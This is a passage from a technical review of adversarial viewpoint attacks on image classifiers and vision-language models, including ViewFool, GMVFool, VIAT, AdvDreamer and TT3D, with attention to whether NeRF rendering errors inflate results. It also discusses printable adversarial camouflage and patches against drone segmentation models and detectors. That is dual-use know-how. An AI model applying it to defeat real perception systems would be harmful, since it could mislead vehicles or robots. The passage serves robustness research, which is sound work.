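The first three parameters are angles. In effect, $\psi$ takes the camera around the object, $\theta$ tilts the picture sideways, and $\phi$ raises or lowers the camera. The other three shift the camera along the three axes. All six have limits, and in the main tests $\psi$ could cover the full circle, $\theta$ could reach 30 degrees either way, and $\phi$ ran from 20 to 160 degrees. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers. There, the camera starts 4 units from the centre and can shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and 0.5 along the others.

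ViewFool looks for a probability distribution $p(v)$ over poses that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\bigl[L(f(R(v)),y)\bigr]+\lambda\,H(p(v)),\qquad H(p(v))=-\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[\log p(v)]$$

The first term is the classifier's average loss on renders from the distribution. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the entropy $H$, which grows as the distribution spreads out. An average can't exceed the maximum, so without the entropy term the best possible distribution would put all its weight on the pose with the highest loss. Dong and colleagues expected a wider distribution to reveal more of the classifier's weaknesses, tolerate imprecise camera placement, reduce the effect of rendering error, and transfer better to other classifiers.

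To keep every pose within the limits, the program draws six numbers $u$ from a Gaussian distribution and converts them:

$$v=a\tanh(u)+b,\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I),\qquad a=\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}{2}$$

For the camera's height, $a$ is 70 degrees and $b$ is 90. A draw of $u=0$ gives $\phi=90$ degrees, $u=1$ gives about 143, and no draw can go past 160. The search adjusts only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the six numbers.

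NeRF rendering is differentiable, so in principle the program could calculate how each pose parameter affects the loss and follow that gradient. But this requires keeping the calculations for every pixel in memory at once. For an image of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 points on each ray, it would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool uses search gradients instead, which it estimates from the losses of randomly sampled poses. With $u=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the directions for improving the average loss are

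$$\tilde\nabla_{\mu}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,\sigma\varepsilon\bigr],\qquad \tilde\nabla_{\sigma}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[L\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2-1)}{2}\Bigr]$$

If samples with a larger $\phi$ have higher losses, the first formula raises the mean of $\phi$. If samples far from the mean have higher losses than those near it, the second formula widens the distribution. The program needs only the classifier's output for each render, so it also works when the classifier's internal workings are hidden.

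The entropy has an exact gradient, which for $\sigma$ is

$$\nabla_{\sigma}H=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1-2\tanh(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\sigma\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Bigr]$$

This grows roughly as $1/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so the pressure to widen is strongest when the distribution has nearly collapsed to a point.

By default, Dong and colleagues' published code makes 100 updates and samples 51 poses for each, for a total of 5,100 renders per object. On one graphics card this takes about 4.5 hours, after 6.5 hours to fit the NeRF. The output is a distribution of poses and its central pose, $v^{*}=a\tanh(\mu^{*})+b$, where $\mu^{*}$ is the final mean.

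### Whether a range of views removes rendering errors

Dong and colleagues argue that rendering errors are unlikely to fool a classifier across a whole range of views. Extending the earlier numerical example gives a rough test of this argument. In that example, the real loss had a variance of 1 and the rendering error had a variance of 0.25, so the real loss accounted for 80% of a single view's score.

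Now suppose the search scores a region by averaging ten neighbouring views, and the real loss is the same in all ten. If their rendering errors are independent, the variance of the average error falls to 0.025, and the real share of the score rises to

$$\frac{1}{1+0.025}\approx 98\%$$

If any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error is $0.25\,(0.8+0.2/10)=0.205$, and the real share is only

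$$\frac{1}{1+0.205}\approx 83\%$$

Adding more would hardly help, because the share can't exceed 83.3% no matter how many views the program averages. The next table applies these figures to the best of 1,000 candidates, with the same failure threshold of 3.2.

| What the search scores | Real share of the score | Amount by which the best score is too high | Chance of a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
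| One view | 80% | 0.72 | 25% |
| Ten views, independent errors | 98% | 0.08 | 50% |
| Ten views, error correlation 0.8 | 83% | 0.60 | 27% |

Averaging doubles the chance that the best finding is real if the rendering errors are independent, but makes almost no difference if they are strongly correlated. The calculation also favors averaging by assuming that the real loss is constant across the ten views. If the real loss varied as much as the rendering error does, averaging would reduce both variations equally and the real share would stay at 80%. Using a range of views therefore helps only when rendering errors change faster than the real loss as the camera moves.

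Some errors change quickly as the camera moves, but floaters and lost texture often persist. If a floater hangs 20 centimetres in front of the rocking chair's backrest and a distant camera moves around the chair by an angle $\alpha$, the floater appears to slide across the backrest by about $20\tan\alpha$ centimetres. That is 2.6 centimetres for 7.5 degrees and 7.9 centimetres for 21.6 degrees, so the floater would usually still cover part of a backrest 45 centimetres wide. A floater a metre in front would slide about 40 centimetres over the larger angle and might no longer cover the backrest at all. If the fit has blurred the weave of the seat, the weave is blurred from every pose in the range.

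Those two angles are the typical spreads of $\phi$ and $\psi$ that ViewFool learned with $\lambda=0.01$, the value used in the main tests. Dong and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ against ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the table shows five of them, with success rates measured on renders.

| $\lambda$ | Success at the central pose | Success across the distribution | Standard deviation of $\psi$ | Standard deviation of $\phi$ |
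|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 92.0% | 4.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.001 | 98% | 90.6% | 15.7° | 6.6° |
| 0.01 | 98% | 88.8% | 21.6° | 7.5° |
| 0.1 | 98% | 88.9% | 22.2° | 8.0° |
| 1 | 92% | 77.0% | 23.9° | 9.2° |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 made the spread of $\psi$ almost five times as wide and lowered the success rate across the distribution by only about three percentage points. The failures on renders therefore cover fairly broad regions. The classifier may have real difficulty with those angles, but a rendering error that persists over 20 degrees could produce the same pattern.

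### Results on digital objects

For the main test, Dong and colleagues took 100 digital models of rigid objects from BlenderKit, a website for 3D assets. They chose common, easily recognised objects that belong to ImageNet's categories. They fitted a NeRF to images of each model, ran the search on the NeRF, and then made a new image of the original model from the central pose. The paper labels these last images "Real", but they are computer renderings, not photographs.

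The table shows the success rates with $\lambda=0.01$. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

| Classifier | Pose parameters searched | Success on NeRF renders | Success on images of the originals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | All six | 98% | 91% | 7 points |
| ViT-B/16 | All six | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| ResNet-50 | The three shifts only | 67% | 46% | 21 points |

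The test used 100 objects, so each percentage point is one object. For ViT-B/16, between 4 and 12 of the 92 successes on renders were false, so at least 80 were confirmed on the original 3D models. Therefore, when the search could use all six parameters, most of the failures it found in each classifier also occurred on the original 3D models.

The result is much worse when the camera can move but not rotate, and at least 21 of the 67 findings are false. Shifting the camera makes the object larger, smaller or off-centre but barely changes its orientation. Fewer of these views are really difficult, so rendering error probably determines more of the results. Rotation alone made ResNet-50 misclassify 96% of the renders, almost as many as varying all six parameters together.

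The evidence that the entropy term reduces the gap is weaker. Dong and colleagues compared $\lambda=0.01$ with $\lambda=0$ for two classifiers and three sets of pose parameters. The difference between renders and originals was smaller with the entropy term in four of the six comparisons and larger in the other two, both limited to shifts. If the term had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the difference would be smaller with the term in at least four of the six about 34% of the time. They ran each experiment only once, because the search was slow, and reported no error bars, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

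The comparison also doesn't directly test the argument about ranges, because ViewFool imaged the originals only from the central pose of each distribution. A direct test would draw many poses from each distribution, image both the original and its reconstruction at each pose, and count how often the classifier fails on the originals. The 88.8% success rate across ResNet-50's distributions was measured only on renders of the reconstructions.

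Dong and colleagues recognise the selection effect. They attribute the lower success on originals to optimising the pose on renders, which may contain artefacts that the originals lack. They also measured image quality at the selected poses. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 33.14 decibels from natural viewpoints and 32.25 from adversarial ones, so the typical error rose from about 5.6 to 6.2 levels out of 255. They conclude that the change of viewpoint is the main cause of the classifier's failures. The small drop in quality suggests that the search didn't favour the worst-reconstructed views, but the size of an error doesn't determine its effect on the classifier. The 91% success rate on the originals supports their conclusion better, because those images contain no NeRF errors.

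This test probably understates the gap for real objects, because the graphics program supplies exact camera poses, constant light and a plain white background, which phone photographs lack.

The classifiers also made many errors without a search. On 100 images of each object from natural viewpoints, ResNet-50 was right 78% of the time and ViT-B/16 only 62%, according to figures that Dong and colleagues published with their code. The documentation calls these images renderings, and they are the comparison set for ImageNet-V, a benchmark made from ViewFool's renders. At random poses across the full range, the classifiers failed roughly half the time. To show that the search increases errors, Dong and colleagues narrowed the range to ±45° for $\psi$, ±7.5° for $\theta$ and ±17.5° for $\phi$. Random poses then misled ResNet-50 27% of the time, compared with 69% for poses drawn from ViewFool's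 distributions and 79% for the poses at their centers. All of these rates come from NeRF renders.

### Moving the camera and changing the classifier

People can't hold a phone at exactly the pose a program has chosen. To simulate this error, Dong and colleagues drew 20 random poses around each central pose and tested ResNet-50 on the renders. They varied each parameter by 1% to 10% of its full range. At 10%, the camera could move up to 36 degrees around the object and 14 degrees up or down. The attack remained more effective under these changes with the entropy term ($\lambda=0.01$) than without it.

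This supports the paper's claim that a wider distribution tolerates imprecise camera placement. It reveals little about the reality gap, because every image came from the same NeRF and could share its errors.

The same limit applies to ViewFool's tests with other classifiers. Poses found with ResNet-50 misled nine other networks on 60% to 90% of renders, and the entropy term raised the rate for all nine. With poses found using ViT-B/16, it raised the rate for six of the nine. Agreement among classifiers suggests that a failure isn't specific to one network, but they were all tested on the same NeRF renders, and a floater that hides part of an object could affect them all.

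The attack also does not account for all of the failures. MLP-Mixer had the highest failure rate, at 90%, but it was wrong on about half of the comparison images from natural viewpoints. Swin-B, a transformer, was wrong on 11% of those images and 60% of the adversarial ones. Both models' error rates rose by 40 to 50 percentage points, although MLP-Mixer's final rate was much higher.

### Phone videos of real objects

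Dong and colleagues then tested eight physical objects: two warplanes, a school bus, a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. Each object sat on white paper to simplify the background for the NeRF, so the warplanes and the bus were presumably models. They took 100 photographs of each object with a handheld phone, estimated the camera poses with COLMAP, fitted a NeRF and ran the search against ResNet-50 with $\lambda=0.01$.

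The phone couldn't be placed at exactly the central pose, so ViewFool used 100 frames from a video filmed around that pose. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of one warplane, the bus, the keyboard and the shoe. It also misclassified 99% of the frames of the loaf, 95% of the pineapple and 81% of the other warplane. It recognised the orange in every frame.

This ViewFool experiment comes closest to testing the argument about ranges, because each video shows a real object from many neighbouring poses. For seven of the eight objects, the failure lasted through most or all of the video. The lighting had also changed, because the videos were filmed after the search, which took about a day. A failure that depended on the exact shadows in the first photographs would have been less likely to persist.

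An orange looks much the same from every side, which may be why no change of viewpoint caused a real failure. If ResNet-50 misclassified a render of the orange, the likely cause would be an error in the rendering.

The 800 frames are much weaker evidence than 800 separate tests, because consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical. For most purposes the sample is eight objects, and seven successes out of eight leave a wide confidence interval. The videos also don't show whether the entropy term mattered, because there were no matching videos around poses found with $\lambda=0$.

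The experiment also lacks a control video. Each object has one correctly classified photograph from a natural viewpoint, but that doesn't give the failure rate for ordinary views of the same object on the same paper. If ResNet-50 failed on 30% of the frames in an ordinary video of the shoe, the change of viewpoint would account for only part of the 100% failure rate. The white paper under the objects may have contributed to some of the errors. ResNet-50 labelled the pineapple "plate" in the render and in the four photographs shown from nearby poses, and a white surface around a round object could plausibly encourage that label.

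The classifier labelled the school bus a "harmonica" in the render, with 99.6% confidence, and in all four photographs, with 39% to 69% confidence. The matching labels make it likely that the render and the photographs were misclassified for the same reason, even though the classifier was much more confident about the render. It labelled the keyboard a "crossword" in the render and in three of the four photographs.

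For a more realistic test, Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure without the paper, using a chair and a keyboard indoors and a street sign and a traffic light outdoors. ResNet-50 again misclassified all four objects in the photographs they show, but this time they give no success rates over video frames. The table shows the labels.

| Object | Wrong label on the render | Labels on the four photographs |
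|---|---|---|
| Chair | Board | Board in all four |
| Keyboard | Matchstick | Mouse in all four |
| Street sign | Mailbox | Cinema, gas pump, unicycle, flagpole |
| Traffic light | Syringe | Canoe, solar dish, stretcher, missile |

Only the chair received the same wrong label in the render and the photographs. For the other three objects, the viewpoints found by the search also caused ResNet-50 to misclassify the photographs, but with different wrong labels. ResNet-50's confidence in the render's label was low for these three, between 10% and 25%, so a small difference between the images could easily have changed the label.

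In these scenes, moving the camera changes the background as well as the angle of the object. Because ResNet-50 gives one label to the whole image, some of the wrong labels might describe something behind the street sign. Photographing the same background without the sign would help separate the two effects.

### Searches with no photograph to check against

Using existing videos can avoid the need to photograph new objects. Dong and colleagues took ten from Objectron, a public collection of videos that each circle an everyday object. They picked videos in which ResNet-50 recognised the object, fitted a NeRF to each, and ran the same search. It succeeded on the renders of all ten objects. For instance, a bicycle was misclassified as a "horizontal bar", and two cameras as "binoculars".

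This 100% success rate can't be compared with a rate on photographs. Other people filmed the objects, so nobody could photograph them from the poses that the search chose, and the original frames show each object only along the camera's path. There is also no original digital model to test instead, as there was for the BlenderKit set. Any number of the ten findings could therefore be false. The phone tests suggest that most are probably real, but the NeRFs in those tests came from photographs taken for the purpose, with white paper under eight of the twelve objects.

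Ruan and colleagues later improved the search. When they plotted ResNet-50's loss against the camera angles, they found several separate regions where it failed, and a single Gaussian can cover only one well. Their method, GMVFool, uses a mixture of several Gaussians and a faster NeRF, which cut the time per object from 8 hours to 3 minutes. In their tests on new digital objects, ViewFool misled ResNet-50 on 91.5% of sampled renders and GMVFool with five Gaussians on 91.6%. GMVFool's distribution was wider, with an entropy of −0.69 compared with −10.14 for ViewFool. That difference is equivalent to making the distribution almost five times as wide along each of the six pose parameters.

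Separate regions could help with the reality gap, because views from opposite sides of a chair are less likely to share a floater than neighbouring views are. However, the search picks each region for its high loss, so each one could still depend on a different rendering error. Ruan and colleagues repeat the claim that a distribution of poses effectively mitigates the reality gap, citing the original ViewFool work, but they measured both methods' success rates only on renders.

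## Benchmarks and training sets made of adversarial renders

Once a search has found viewpoints that make one classifier fail, other researchers can reuse the renders to test or train other classifiers. The rendering errors stay in the images, so they can affect the results for every model tested or trained on them.

### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues built ImageNet-V from the ranges of poses that ViewFool had found for its 100 digital objects. They drew 100 poses for each object, which gave 10,000 renders on a white background. All the poses came from searches against ResNet-50, because poses found that way misled other classifiers more often than poses found with ViT-B/16.

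Most of the 40 classifiers tested labelled 70% to 80% of images correctly from natural viewpoints, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer called MAE ViT-H. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same design. Training on pixel attacks or distorted images makes classifiers more robust in other tests, but it gave poor results here.

The natural-view images were also computer-made and show the same digital objects, 100 times each. A classifier's general difficulty with computer-made images therefore lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the natural views came from the NeRFs or from the original 3D models. If they came from the original models, the drop also includes the NeRFs' errors, but these probably explain only a small part of it. ResNet-50's error rate was about 19% on the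 natural-view images used to fit the NeRFs and about 89% on renders from ViewFool's poses, a difference of 70 percentage points. In the earlier test at the central poses, replacing the NeRF renders with images of the original models lowered the error rate by only 7 points.

At random poses across the full range, ResNet-50 failed on 54% of renders, so unusual angles alone account for about 35 points of the 70-point drop. The search added the other 35 points, where rendering errors selected by the search could matter most.

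The choice of target model affects which classifiers look robust. Transformers did best on ImageNet-V, which was built by searching against ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Ruan and colleagues later made ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 renders of 1,000 objects, by searching against ViT-B/16. On that set, ViT-B/16 scored 11.8% and ResNet-50 scored 15.7%, though another transformer, Swin-B, scored 24.0%. A benchmark built against one model is harder for that model than for others, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

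ImageNet-V has fewer independent examples than its 10,000 images suggest, because it has 100 images of each object. If a classifier got all the images of an object right or all of them wrong, the standard error of a 50% score would be 5 points. It would be 0.5 points for 10,000 unrelated images, and the true standard error lies somewhere between the two.

### Training on the views that cause failures

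Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) uses such renders to improve a classifier. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, alternate between searching for difficult views and training on them:

$$\min_{W}\sum_{i}\max_{p(v_i)}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\bigl[L(f_W(R(v_i)),y_i)\bigr]+\lambda H(p(v_i))\Bigr]$$

Here $W$ is the classifier's weights, and $p(v_i)$ is the distribution of poses for object $i$. The inner step uses GMVFool, the faster search with several Gaussians, to find poses where the current classifier has a high loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on renders from those poses. A classifier trained only on the first set of difficult views could learn those and remain weak on others, so the program keeps updating the search as the classifier changes.

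A full search for every object in every round would take too long, so the program searches all the objects once, then updates one randomly chosen object per category in each round. It also sometimes borrows poses from another object of the same category, because Ruan and colleagues found that similar objects, such as different sofas, cause failures from similar angles. The classifier trains for 60 rounds on adversarial renders mixed with ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.

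The objects come from IM3D, a collection of 1,000 digital objects that Ruan and colleagues made for this purpose, with ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. They fitted a fast type of NeRF to images of each object. They trained on nine objects per category and kept the tenth for testing. The table shows accuracy on GMVFool's adversarial renders of the test objects.

| Images added to the ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
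|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Renders from natural views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Renders from random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Renders from adversarial views (VIAT) | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs hardly changed after VIAT, at 85.7% for ResNet-50 and 92.6% for ViT-B/16. The method works on new renders of this kind, but part of the improvement may come from the models adapting to the look of IM3D renders, as happened with driving models trained on ordinary renders. Training on renders from natural views alone improved ResNet-50 by 10 points and ViT-B/16 by 17, even though those renders contain few difficult angles.

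In a longer version of the work, Ruan and colleagues report that VIAT raised accuracy on ImageNet-V+ from 11.8% to 75.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 24.0% to 79.3% for Swin-B. These gains are hard to interpret because ImageNet-V+ shows the IM3D objects, and nine tenths of those are in VIAT's training set. The table above is better evidence because it uses only the test objects.

### Results on photographs

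VIAT helped much less on photographs. Ruan and colleagues report these results only for ResNet-50. The last column of the next table shows the reduction in the error rate divided by the original error rate, which helps in comparing easy and hard test sets.

| Test images | Type | Standard training | VIAT | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM3D test objects, adversarial views | Renders | 9.0% | 59.6% | 56% |
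| ImageNet-V | Renders | 28.2% | 39.0% | 15% |
| MIRO | Photographs | 57.4% | 65.9% | 20% |
| Objectron, average of five categories | Video frames | 70.9% | 73.2% | 8% |
| CO3D | Photographs | 64.7% | 66.0% | 4% |
| ObjectNet | Photographs | 35.9% | 37.4% | 2% |
| OOWL | Photographs | 51.4% | 52.1% | 1% |

The largest gain on photographs was on MIRO, which shows objects from all directions and so probably includes more of the angles that VIAT trains for. On Objectron, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. Training on renders from random views made almost no difference on ObjectNet, CO3D or OOWL.

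In these tests, therefore, only a little of the robustness learned from renders carries over to photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIAT, because nobody chose the photographs for their adversarial viewpoints, and many probably show objects from ordinary angles. A fairer test would be to photograph new objects from poses that fool the original classifier, then run both the original and the VIAT-trained classifier on the photographs. The ImageNet-V result suggests that photographs aren't the only difficulty, since VIAT removed only 15% of the errors on that set, which also consists of renders but shows different objects.

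ObjectNet is a useful comparison because it contains no rendering errors. Its photographs vary the background, the camera's viewpoint and the object's rotation by design. The standard ResNet-50 scored 85.6% on ImageNet photographs and 35.9% on ObjectNet, although the two scores cover somewhat different categories. The classifier evidently has serious trouble with real photographs too. But an ObjectNet photograph may show a chair lying on its side on a bed, so the classifier's errors can come from the background as well as the angle. ImageNet-V avoids this problem by using a white background, but its images are renders. ObjectNet also wasn't built by searching for the worst view of each object, so its scores measure accuracy on varied views rather than the most difficult ones.

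### A guarantee that applies only to renders

Ruan and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, called ViewRS, that a classifier's answer won't change when the camera moves slightly. The method averages the classifier's answers over many random poses near the pose $v$:

$$\hat{g}(v)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\bigl[f(R(v+\epsilon))\bigr],\qquad r=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise of size $s$, $p_A$ is the average probability of the leading label, and $r$ is how far the pose can move before that label might change. Ruan and colleagues set $s$ to 0.1. If $p_A$ is 0.9, then $r$ is about 0.128, so the camera can move roughly 23 degrees around the object if nothing else changes. For ordinary starting views, VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, and the share of objects it classified correctly under this test from 41% to 77%.

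However, the formula contains the renderer $R$, so the guarantee covers only the classifier's averaged outputs on the NeRF's renders. A photograph from the same pose could still get a different label. Extending the guarantee to real objects would also require showing that the difference between render and photograph can't change the label at any pose within the radius.

### Mixing renders with real images

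VIAT also takes a lot of computing time, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Omniview-Tuning* at about 400 hours on a graphics card for ResNet-50 with 1,000 objects. For CLIP, a larger model that matches images with written descriptions, they replaced the search over NeRFs with a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned images. About half are renders of 24,495 digital objects, and most of the rest are frames from real videos. During training, the program finds the views of an object that CLIP represents most differently from its other views, and makes their representations more similar.

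Training on this collection of renders and real video frames raised the accuracy of three versions of CLIP by an average of 9 to 10 points on three viewpoint benchmarks. Accuracy on other unusual images, such as sketches, fell by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The average combines ImageNet-V+, which consists of renders, with two other benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much CLIP improved on photographs. IM3D objects also appear in both the training collection and ImageNet-V+, which may have inflated the gain. Including real video frames is still a sensible response to the weak results on photographs, because it prevents the model from relying on the look of renders alone.

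### AdvDreamer: variations from one photograph

VIAT and ViewFool need many images of each object, but *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph. Its program cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it, and uses a pretrained network to guess the object's full 3D shape, including parts the photograph doesn't show, such as the back of a chair seen from the front. It then rotates, moves or resizes the object, and a diffusion model blends it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

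The search looks for changes that make the correct description a poor match for the image. With $s_i$ as the similarity between the image and the description "a photo of a" followed by label $i$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

where $t$ is the correct label. In a search that only raised this loss, the program often produced distorted objects. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to score how realistic and physically plausible each image looks, using 120,000 examples that GPT-4o scored and volunteers checked. At each step the program takes the ten candidates with the highest loss and keeps the five that look most natural.

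The scoring network improved the images but did not make them fully convincing. On a 5-point scale, GPT-4o's average rating of their realism rose from 1.60 to 2.52, and its rating of their plausibility rose from 1.39 to 2.57. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, rose from 48.6% to 54.0%, so some of its earlier failures were due to unnatural images.

OpenCLIP was right on 98.0% of the original photographs. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% with random changes to the object, 54.0% with changes drawn from the adversarial distribution, and 18.0% with the single pose at the centre of that distribution. GPT-4o's accuracy at answering questions about images fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random changes and to 50.3% at the adversarial centre, so random changes caused about three quarters of its drop. The drop from random changes includes any damage done by the program's cutting, guessing and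 blending. One could measure that damage by testing the models on photographs that the program had processed without moving the object.

Ruan and colleagues also tested 12 real objects from homes and streets. They generated an adversarial image of each, then filmed the real object in a similar pose, which gave 3,807 video frames. They ran two tests on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images.

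| Test | Original photographs | Generated images | Frames of the real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming the object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 100.0% | 25.0% | 45.1% |

The attack on OpenCLIP succeeded on 100% of generated images but only 48.7% of real frames. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the data and the camera, and conclude that the failures come from the 3D changes rather than poor image quality. The OpenCLIP results only partly support that conclusion. More of the effect carried over to real frames for LLaVA-1.5, whose multiple-choice accuracy dropped by 58 points on generated images and 50 on real frames.

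ViewFool's failures carried over to real objects more reliably than AdvDreamer's. This may be because 100 photographs give a more accurate model of an object than a single photograph does, but the two tests also used different objects and classifiers. AdvDreamer's percentages are less precise than 3,807 frames might suggest, because the frames show only 12 objects.

### Vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues tested several vision-language models on photographs, ordinary IM3D images and adversarial renders. The ordinary IM3D images show digital objects from many sides without an adversarial search, which helps to separate the effect of the search from the effect of using digital objects and varied viewpoints.

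| Model | ImageNet photographs | Ordinary IM3D views | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |

CLIP with ViT-L/14 fell 6 points from photographs to digital objects and another 28 on adversarial views. BLIP-2 did better on digital objects than on photographs, then fell 26 points on adversarial views. Unfamiliarity with digital objects therefore explains little of the drop for these two models. The adversarial renders probably contain NeRF errors that the ordinary views lack, so the drop on adversarial views isn't purely an effect of viewpoint.

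By 2024, at least one model could recognize objects in unusual poses almost as accurately as people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on renders of 51 digital objects, shown upright and at random rotations. They had to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The GPT-4 and Claude models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the weaker models.

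The images came directly from the 3D models, so they contain no reconstruction errors, and the people's scores confirm that the objects were recognisable. Dong and colleagues say the objects in ViewFool's images are recognisable too, but didn't test this with people. Recognisability matters because some angles hide what an object is, and a model's failure at those angles may reveal little about the model. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine vision models, separates these "accidental" viewpoints from merely uncommon ones.

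The 50% ceiling from 2022 therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit on current models. Much of the testing in 2026 concerns other skills. *CrossView* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine views from several cameras. The models score almost perfectly on standard single-camera tests, but only 25% to 47% when counting objects across cameras. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) finds that open and proprietary models have trouble matching objects between views and detecting inconsistencies. A model could fail both tests and still recognize individual objects from any angle.

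Robot-control models can still be very sensitive to the camera's position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changing the camera reduced their success rate from over 90% to below 30%, and suggests that such models overfit to the viewpoints they trained on. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests object recognition without renders. It gives a vision model labelled images of real objects from some angles and measures how accurately the model outlines objects from angles it hasn't seen.

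## Altered objects: from an optimised reconstruction to a physical test

If a search has changed the colours or shape of a chair, a physical test requires making the altered chair. The optimised radiance field must be converted into a solid surface with fixed colours, and a printer must reproduce that surface. A real camera then photographs the printed chair under real light. Any of these steps can weaken the attack.

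### What each step can lose

A radiance field has no definite surface to print. The usual way to create one is marching cubes, an algorithm that divides space into small cubes, compares the density at their corners with a threshold, and builds a mesh of triangles where the density crosses it. This conversion removes faint haze but turns any floater denser than the threshold into a solid lump.

The conversion can also change colours, because a pixel in a NeRF render mixes the colours of several points along a ray, while a mesh shows only the colour at its surface. Suppose the first point near the chair's seat has an opacity of 0.5 and a brightness of 200, and everything behind it has a brightness of 100. The NeRF pixel has a brightness of 150, but if the threshold places the surface just behind the first point, the corresponding mesh pixel has a brightness of 100.

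Colours in a radiance field can change with the viewing direction. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes an attack that relies on this, altering Gaussian-splat scenes so that an object's colours change with the camera's angle. An ordinary print can't do this, because matte ink looks much the same from every side.

The mesh's colours then go into a texture map, a flat image that wraps around the object, and any detail finer than the map's pixels disappears. Some attacks don't produce a usable map. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) tested several camouflage patterns on a 1:20 model car, but could reproduce some of them only by printing rendered images, because the methods behind them had coloured each triangle of the mesh independently. Such a print already contains the perspective and shading of one viewpoint, so it differs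 from the optimised pattern.

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the loss by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Mean chroma, which measures how far colours are from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. These results apply to one printer and one flat material, and a 3D printer would have its own figures.

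Duller colours don't always make an attack weaker. Shrestha and colleagues designed patches for the roofs of vehicles seen from a drone. They optimised one version with an evenly spaced set of screen colours and another with only the colours their printer had produced, with all other settings the same. On simulated images, the printable version worked better against three of six standard segmentation models, which label every pixel. It worked worse against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes written descriptions, and against two of four object detectors. The remaining comparisons showed no clear difference.

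The choice of hues also mattered. Palettes with equal numbers of colours, equal lightness and equal chroma had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, after subtracting the rate for an ordinary design of the same size. Giving the search the printer's measured colours is therefore safer than guessing how much a limited palette will lower the success rate. These comparisons used only simulated images, so they don't measure how much less effective a printed patch is when its designer ignores the printer's colour limits.

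Lighting can distort the colours again. If part of the chair was in half shade during the capture, the radiance field may store that part at half its true brightness. A print of the stored colour, placed in half shade, will appear at a quarter of the true brightness. Lighting is a greater problem for cars outdoors, and *R-PGA* (2026) designs camouflage for them using Gaussian splats that can be relit.

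Finally, the camera may be too far away to record the pattern. One of the drone patches was 2 metres wide and had 256 by 256 texture pixels. In a photograph where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the patch would be about 36 pixels wide, so each image pixel would average about seven texture pixels in each direction. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) design textures to mislead a robot with a camera on its wrist. They optimise coarse patterns at long distances first, then add fine detail for closer views.

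### TT3D: an attack on printed objects

TT3D, which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, avoids some of these losses by extracting the mesh before it begins the attack. It first fits a grid-based NeRF, which stores appearance in a grid of numbers and uses a small network to turn them into colours. Marching cubes then produces the mesh. During the attack, the program computes each corner's colour from the grid and the network, renders the mesh, and adjusts the parameters so that a classifier chooses a target label:

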